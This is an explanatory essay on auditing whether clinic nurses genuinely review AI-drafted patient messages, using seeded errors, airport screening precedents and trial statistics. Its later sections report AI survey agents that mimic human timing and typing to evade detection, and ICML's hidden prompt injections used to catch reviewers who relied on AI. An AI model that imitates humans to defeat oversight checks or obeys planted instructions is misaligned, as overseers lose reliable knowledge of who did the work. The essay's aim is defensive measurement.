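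The clinic can look at how quickly nurses answer the attestation questions, whether their answers vary and whether they copy text. This can expose some nurses who didn't check a draft, but it can't show that the others did. To find out whether they did, the clinic has to know which drafts were faulty and see whether the nurses flagged them.

### What the logs can show

Survey researchers have simple formulas for spotting careless answers. Barge and Gehlbach (2012), in *Using the Theory of Satisficing to Evaluate the Quality of Survey Data*, measure straightlining by looking at blocks of at least five similar questions. A block counts against someone if all their answers in it are identical, so that the standard deviation is zero:

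straightlining index = blocks with identical answers ÷ blocks the person saw

Someone who straightlines in two blocks out of three scores 0.67. On the clinic's original form, good and bad reviewers would both score close to 1, since most drafts are sound. The index becomes useful if the clinic counts only drafts whose correct answers differ, such as the reply about a flu vaccination that the patient has already had:

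clinic's index = drafts with identical answers ÷ drafts whose correct answers are not all the same

A nurse who gives five yeses on nine of ten such drafts scores 0.9 and is evidently not judging the statements separately. But the clinic can calculate this score only for drafts that somebody has already checked. The rewritten form asks for doses and dates, so the closest a nurse could come to straightlining would be to mark the first sentence of every draft as its riskiest assumption.

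For speed, Barge and Gehlbach divide the time someone took by the number of questions answered. People at or above the most common time per question score 0, and the fastest person scores 1. Somebody nearly always scores 1, even in a group of careful readers, so the clinic would do better with a fixed minimum:

time floor = words to read ÷ fastest plausible reading speed + time to open the record

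Suppose the patient's message and the draft total 200 words, nobody can read for errors faster than 400 words a minute, and the record takes five seconds to open. Checking the draft then takes at least 35 seconds, so a nurse who approves it in eight seconds has not checked it. However, a nurse with an hour for 100 drafts has only 36 seconds for each. If most of its nurses spend less than the minimum time, the clinic should look at their workload before blaming them.

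Copied text is also a sign that a reviewer may not be evaluating the drafts. If a nurse gives the same reason for rejecting a reply about insulin and a reply about a knee X-ray, the nurse probably didn't write it with either draft in mind.

These signs miss failures that look like careful work. A nurse who leaves a draft open while answering the phone will meet any minimum review time. So will a nurse who reads the draft slowly but never opens the record. Requiring answers also hides some carelessness. Barge and Gehlbach found at least one sign of satisficing in 61% of nearly 21,000 Lithuanian students. The most common sign was skipping a question, which 39% did. The clinic's form doesn't allow skipping, so people who would have skipped a question may tick yes instead.

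Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at patterns over time, such as whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers look for more information when the stakes are higher. The second pattern is promising for the clinic, because a nurse should open the record more often for a reply about blood thinners than for one about parking. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking these patterns is workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less useful once people start aiming for it. A nurse who knows that the clinic counts opened records can open each one without reading it.

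The clinic could also show a nurse the same draft twice, some weeks apart. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving repeated items to people who rate AI replies. If the nurse approves the draft the first time and rejects it the second, with the same record on the screen, at least one of those decisions was wrong. This test would not detect a nurse who approves every draft, because the two decisions would always match.

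### Planted errors and second reviews

A *seeded error* is a mistake that the clinic deliberately places among the real drafts. For example, somebody changes 10 mg to 20 mg in a correct draft and sees whether the nurse flags it. Since the clinic knows which drafts have seeded errors, it can calculate a catch rate, the share of those drafts that nurses flag.

In a blind second review, a colleague reviews some of the same drafts without seeing the nurse's verdicts. This measures how well nurses catch the errors the AI really makes, but it takes far more time. If 3% of drafts are faulty, a colleague would have to review about 1,330 to come across 40 errors. At three minutes each, that would take 67 hours, even if the colleague missed nothing.

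The colleague will miss some errors, so the clinic can only estimate the nurse's catch rate from the errors the colleague found. If the colleague found 48 and the nurse had flagged 24 of those, the estimate is 50%. This estimate is probably too high, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot and both of them will have missed those.

Seeded errors are therefore better for routine measurement. Second reviews are most useful for checking that the seeded errors resemble the AI's real ones, and can be done much less often.

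### How airports test their screeners

Airport security provides a well-documented precedent. Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray machine adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the machine immediately shows whether it had projected one. EU rules require more training for screeners whose catch rate falls below a set level. The projected threats are also meant to counteract the prevalence effect, since screeners hardly ever see a real bomb.

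In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners whose catch rate on projected threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Projected threats can therefore help to distinguish strong screeners from weak ones.

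Projected threats also make screeners look better than they are. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests but a larger share of the projected threats, around 90% in the later years. Their catch rate on projected threats rose during the study, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had got used to the images. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

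Some of the projected threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images. They judged that 34% either had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags. If screeners learn to look for fakes, they may become good at finding projected threats without getting better at finding real ones.

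A nurse could learn the same trick if whoever plants the error changes the dose in one sentence and forgets to change it in the next. The best errors to plant would probably be ones that the AI made in earlier drafts and somebody caught, adapted to fit another patient's message. They would also reflect the AI's actual weaknesses. In 2019, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, criticised one of the two offices that run covert tests for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) for choosing what to test largely by professional judgement. GAO saw little assurance that the office's tests targeted the most likely threats.

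People can also recognise the tester. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), the TSA hired a contractor to repeat the covert tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and several airports reported trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't know. The clinic should therefore have someone outside the nurses' team choose and place the seeds. It can tell the nurses that seeds exist, just as the screeners knew about the covert tests, but not when to expect one.

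The TSA also reassesses images that screeners often miss, in case they are unrealistically hard. The clinic should do the same, because a nurse can't catch a wrong dose if the right one isn't in the record.

### Keeping planted errors away from patients

Unlike a planted gun, which exists only on the screener's monitor, a planted dose could reach a patient. The clinic can prevent this by having the software hold every reply that contains a seed, whatever the nurse clicks. The block should be in the system that sends the replies, so that a fault in the form can't release a seeded reply.

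Airports also show how to finish a review that contains a planted error. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* describes how a screener who misses a projected threat gets a message saying so. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, a screener who caught a projected threat had to inspect the same bag again without it. At the clinic, the software would reveal the planted error after the nurse's verdict, then show the original draft for an ordinary review.

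The clinic should plant errors only in the draft, never in the patient's record, because another clinician might act on a false entry. It should also avoid planting errors in replies to urgent messages, since the second review delays those replies.

The feedback could cause mistakes. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only see projected threats may assume a bag is safe when told that none was projected. A nurse who correctly flagged a wrong dose might likewise withdraw the objection after reading "no planted error in this draft". The software should therefore show nurses feedback when they catch or miss a planted error, but not on other drafts.

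### What 40 seeds can tell the clinic

Suppose a nurse catches 26 of 40 seeds, or 65%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the margin of error around a percentage *p* based on *n* cases:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The 95% confidence interval (*z* = 1.96) runs from about 50% to 78%. If the seeded errors are about as hard to catch as those in the Biro simulation, the clinic can be fairly sure that the nurse does better than the doctors in that study, who caught a third of the errors. But it can't tell whether the nurse catches half of the seeded errors or three-quarters.

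Comparing nurses with one another takes even more seeds. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences. They extended this to other numbers of threats with the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a test *k* times as long as one with reliability *r*:

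new reliability = kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

With 40 seeds, *k* is 0.4 and the reliability falls to 0.48. If nurses differ from one another about as much as screeners do, more than half of the variation in their scores would be due to chance.

Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. At their airport, reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 projected threats per screener. At one seed a day, the clinic would need about ten months to reach that number. Three a day would be faster, but would raise the share of faulty drafts from 3% to about 6%, and people tend to catch more errors when errors are more common.

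The clinic should therefore use its first seeds to judge the form, because it can pool the results from all its nurses. It might offer a break or some help to a nurse who misses several in a row, but it shouldn't tie anyone's pay to their results on 40 seeds.

### Flagging more or discriminating better

A nurse can catch more seeds by flagging more drafts. Suppose one nurse catches 65% of the faulty drafts and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, while another catches 75% and wrongly flags 20%. The second nurse catches more faulty drafts but may be worse at telling them from sound ones.

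Psychologists measure this ability with *d′* (pronounced "d prime"). The idea is that every draft arouses some amount of suspicion, that faulty drafts arouse more on average, and that a nurse flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. A nurse with a lower threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms. The distance between the average suspicion for faulty drafts and for sound ones, in standard deviations, is

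d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Someone who flags drafts at random scores 0. The first nurse scores 0.39 + 1.28 = 1.67, and the second scores 0.67 + 0.84, or 1.52 before rounding. By this measure, the second nurse flags more but discriminates less.

That conclusion depends on the formula for d′, which assumes that suspicion varies as much among faulty items as among sound ones. This assumption fails in airport screening. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), 31 screeners inspected some images normally and others after being told to flag more readily. Their d′ fell when they flagged more, although their ability presumably had not changed. One likely reason is that some threats are obvious and others are hard to see, so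 the suspicion they arouse varies widely.

Sterchi and colleagues recommend also reporting a measure that allows for this:

d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here *s* is the spread of suspicion among sound items divided by the spread among faulty ones. In their second experiment, with 124 security officers, they estimated *s* at about 0.5.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | d_a with s = 0.5 |
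|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | 1.30 |
| Second nurse | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 1.39 |

The order reverses. The first nurse discriminates better if *s* is above about 0.66, and the second does if *s* is below that. The clinic doesn't know its own value of *s*, and AI drafts contain a mixture of obvious and subtle errors, so the clinic shouldn't rank these two nurses by d′ alone.

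The clinic can compare the consequences instead. With three faulty drafts a day, the second nurse stops 0.3 more errors than the first and raises 9.7 more false alarms. That is about 32 extra false alarms for each extra error stopped. If each false alarm takes a colleague three minutes, they take a little over an hour and a half in total. The clinic might find this worthwhile for dangerous doses but not for wrong appointment times.

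The clinic can measure false alarms fairly easily because a colleague already looks at every flagged draft. Buser and colleagues could not measure them because their airport's system did not separate false alarms from bags rejected for oversized bottles of liquid.

### A trial of the rewritten form

The clinic should test the rewritten form by randomly assigning nurses to use either the form or a single "approve" button. It should randomise nurses rather than drafts, since a nurse who gets used to looking up the dose for the form may also do so when using the button. Both groups should have the medication list on the same screen, because otherwise an improvement might come from the layout. They should also get the same seeds at the same rate, and the colleague who judges the nurses' objections shouldn't know which group each nurse is in.

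The trial shouldn't count the first few weeks, because nurses may pay more attention to the form while it is new, as the students did with the app warnings. One seed every other day from the fifth week to the eighth would give ten seeds per nurse.

Suppose nurses catch 40% of the seeds with the approve button, and the clinic wants to detect a rise to 55%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise that size if it is real, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The number of seeds needed in each group is

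n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45] ÷ (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170

This treats every seed as independent, but ten seeds reviewed by the same nurse tell the clinic less than ten seeds reviewed by different nurses. If each nurse reviews *m* seeds and results from the same nurse have a correlation of ρ, the clinic has to multiply the number by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten seeds per nurse and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 323 seeds. This requires 33 nurses per group, or 66 in total.

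Even with 30 seeds per nurse, the trial would need 23 nurses in each group, and no number of seeds would bring that below 17. A smaller clinic could join with others, or have every nurse use both forms for a month each, in random order. Using both forms would largely cancel out differences between nurses, so about 16 nurses with ten seeds on each form might be enough. But nurses who start with the rewritten form may keep looking up doses after they switch to the approve button, which would make the rewritten form seem less useful than it is.

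The trial should measure success by how much the form widens the gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, not by the catch rate alone. Including false alarms adds little uncertainty, because each group will review thousands of sound drafts.

### When to drop the form

The clinic should write down its rule before the trial starts, because people who have spent months on a form will be tempted to find a reason to keep it. With 323 seeds in each group, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 10.5 percentage points either way. This suggests the following rule:

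| How much wider the gap is with the form | Decision |
|---|---|
| More than 10.5 points | Keep the form |
| 4.5 to 10.5 points | Repeat the trial once, combine the results, and drop the form unless the improvement is now larger than the margin of error |
| Less than 4.5 points | Drop the form |

A result below 4.5 points rules out, with 95% confidence, the 15-point improvement the clinic hoped for. If the form has no effect, the clinic will drop it under this rule after the first trial about 80% of the time. If the form adds 15 points, the chance of wrongly dropping it is about 2.5% after the first trial and nearly 4% once the repeat trial is included.

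In doubtful cases, the rule favours dropping the form because the form takes time. If it adds 20 seconds to each of 100 drafts a day, it uses 33 minutes that a nurse could spend looking at records. A clinic that would accept a five-point improvement needs a different rule and a much larger trial, with about 2,900 seeds in each group.

If the clinic drops the form, nurses would still review drafts and use the approve button, and the clinic could use the time saved for a better screen for risky drafts or for second reviews. It should then record only that a nurse approved the reply, not that the nurse checked the dose. If the clinic keeps the form, it should continue planting a few errors, since nurses may be less careful after a year than after two months.

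### When an AI fills in the form

So far the nurse has answered the questions, but an AI assistant in the nurse's browser could read them and fill in the form. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to take surveys while posing as a person. It made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Two of the 20 checks asked for a commitment to pay attention, and the agent always passed those.

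It also makes most of the signs in the clinic's logs unreliable, because the agent waits as long as a person would need to read each question, types one letter at a time with occasional typos, and varies its wording. Ordinary code handles the timing and typing, while o4-mini, a model now well behind the best, chooses and words the answers from a prompt of about 500 words.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the problem. One of these authors works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave a survey with 12 detection tests to AI agents, to respondents on seven platforms and to 211 people they met in person. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed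 at least one of the five tests that worked best, compared with 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 2.4% of the people tested in person.

Typing patterns were the most effective test. They exposed every agent whose designer didn't know the tests, but an agent built with full knowledge of them was never caught. Zhang and colleagues doubt that survey cheats would use such an agent, because it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. This may not apply to a clinic that already pays for its nurses' AI tools.

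The clinic also has to worry about a real nurse getting help from an AI, which is harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss people who use AI to improve their own answers. When a person assisted ChatGPT Atlas, an AI browser, the five tests flagged only two-thirds of its surveys. Such help may be common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question, although some of them may not have been using AI.

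### A promise not to use AI

The clinic could have nurses promise to answer the form themselves. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried this with the researchers who reviewed papers for its 2026 meeting. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of rules, one that banned AI and one that allowed it for limited purposes. The organisers assigned the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

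To catch violations, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper that told any AI reading it to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. A person checked every review that the method flagged. The organisers found that 506 people who had agreed not to use AI had used it in 795 reviews, and they rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule.

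The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but the share of reviewers who kept their promise can't be worked out from this figure because many had never made one. The method also caught only careless cases, mainly people who gave the whole paper to an AI and pasted in its answer. The trick was easy to get around and was public knowledge for almost the entire reviewing period. The true number of violations is therefore probably higher, though nobody knows by how much.

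The clinic shouldn't copy the hidden instructions, because an AI tool it uses legitimately might follow one hidden in a draft or a record and put the odd phrase in a message to a patient.

### Which signs survive

An AI that fills in the form might check the draft. In Anthropic's study, the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. If a nurse's AI assistant compares the draft's dose with the medication list, patients may be safer than they were when the nurse ticked yes unaided. The form would still be false, because it would record that a nurse had checked the draft.

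The result depends on which AI does the checking. If the model that wrote the draft also fills in the form, it may misread the record the same way twice. An error planted by a person wouldn't reveal this, because the AI didn't make that mistake and might easily spot it. Seeding drafts with errors based on the AI's own past mistakes would give a more realistic catch rate.

| Sign | What it can still show if an AI may have filled in the form |
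|---|---|
| Completed form | Nothing about checking |
| Time, varied answers, original wording | Very little, because an AI agent can imitate all three |
| Log of opened records | That someone or something opened the record |
| Typing patterns | That some answers came from an AI, though many nurses with AI help would pass |
| Seeded errors | Whether planted errors get stopped, but not who stopped them |
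| Blind second review | Whether the AI's real errors get stopped, provided the second reviewer works independently |

The last two still work because they measure what happens to faulty drafts. That is enough if the clinic only wants to protect its patients, but if the law requires a person to be meaningfully involved, the clinic also has to know what the nurse did. A colleague could stop by just after an approval, with the draft off the screen, and ask what the nurse had compared it with. A nurse who had looked at the medication list should be able to say so and describe roughly what it showed. A few such conversations a month wouldn't be enough to score any nurse reliably, but they would be harder to hand over to an AI than the form.

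If nurses are already using AI to check doses, the clinic should find out why, then consider running the check itself on every draft before a nurse sees it. The clinic could test the check with the same seeds, record the result under the check's name, and ask the nurses only about what the check can't settle.
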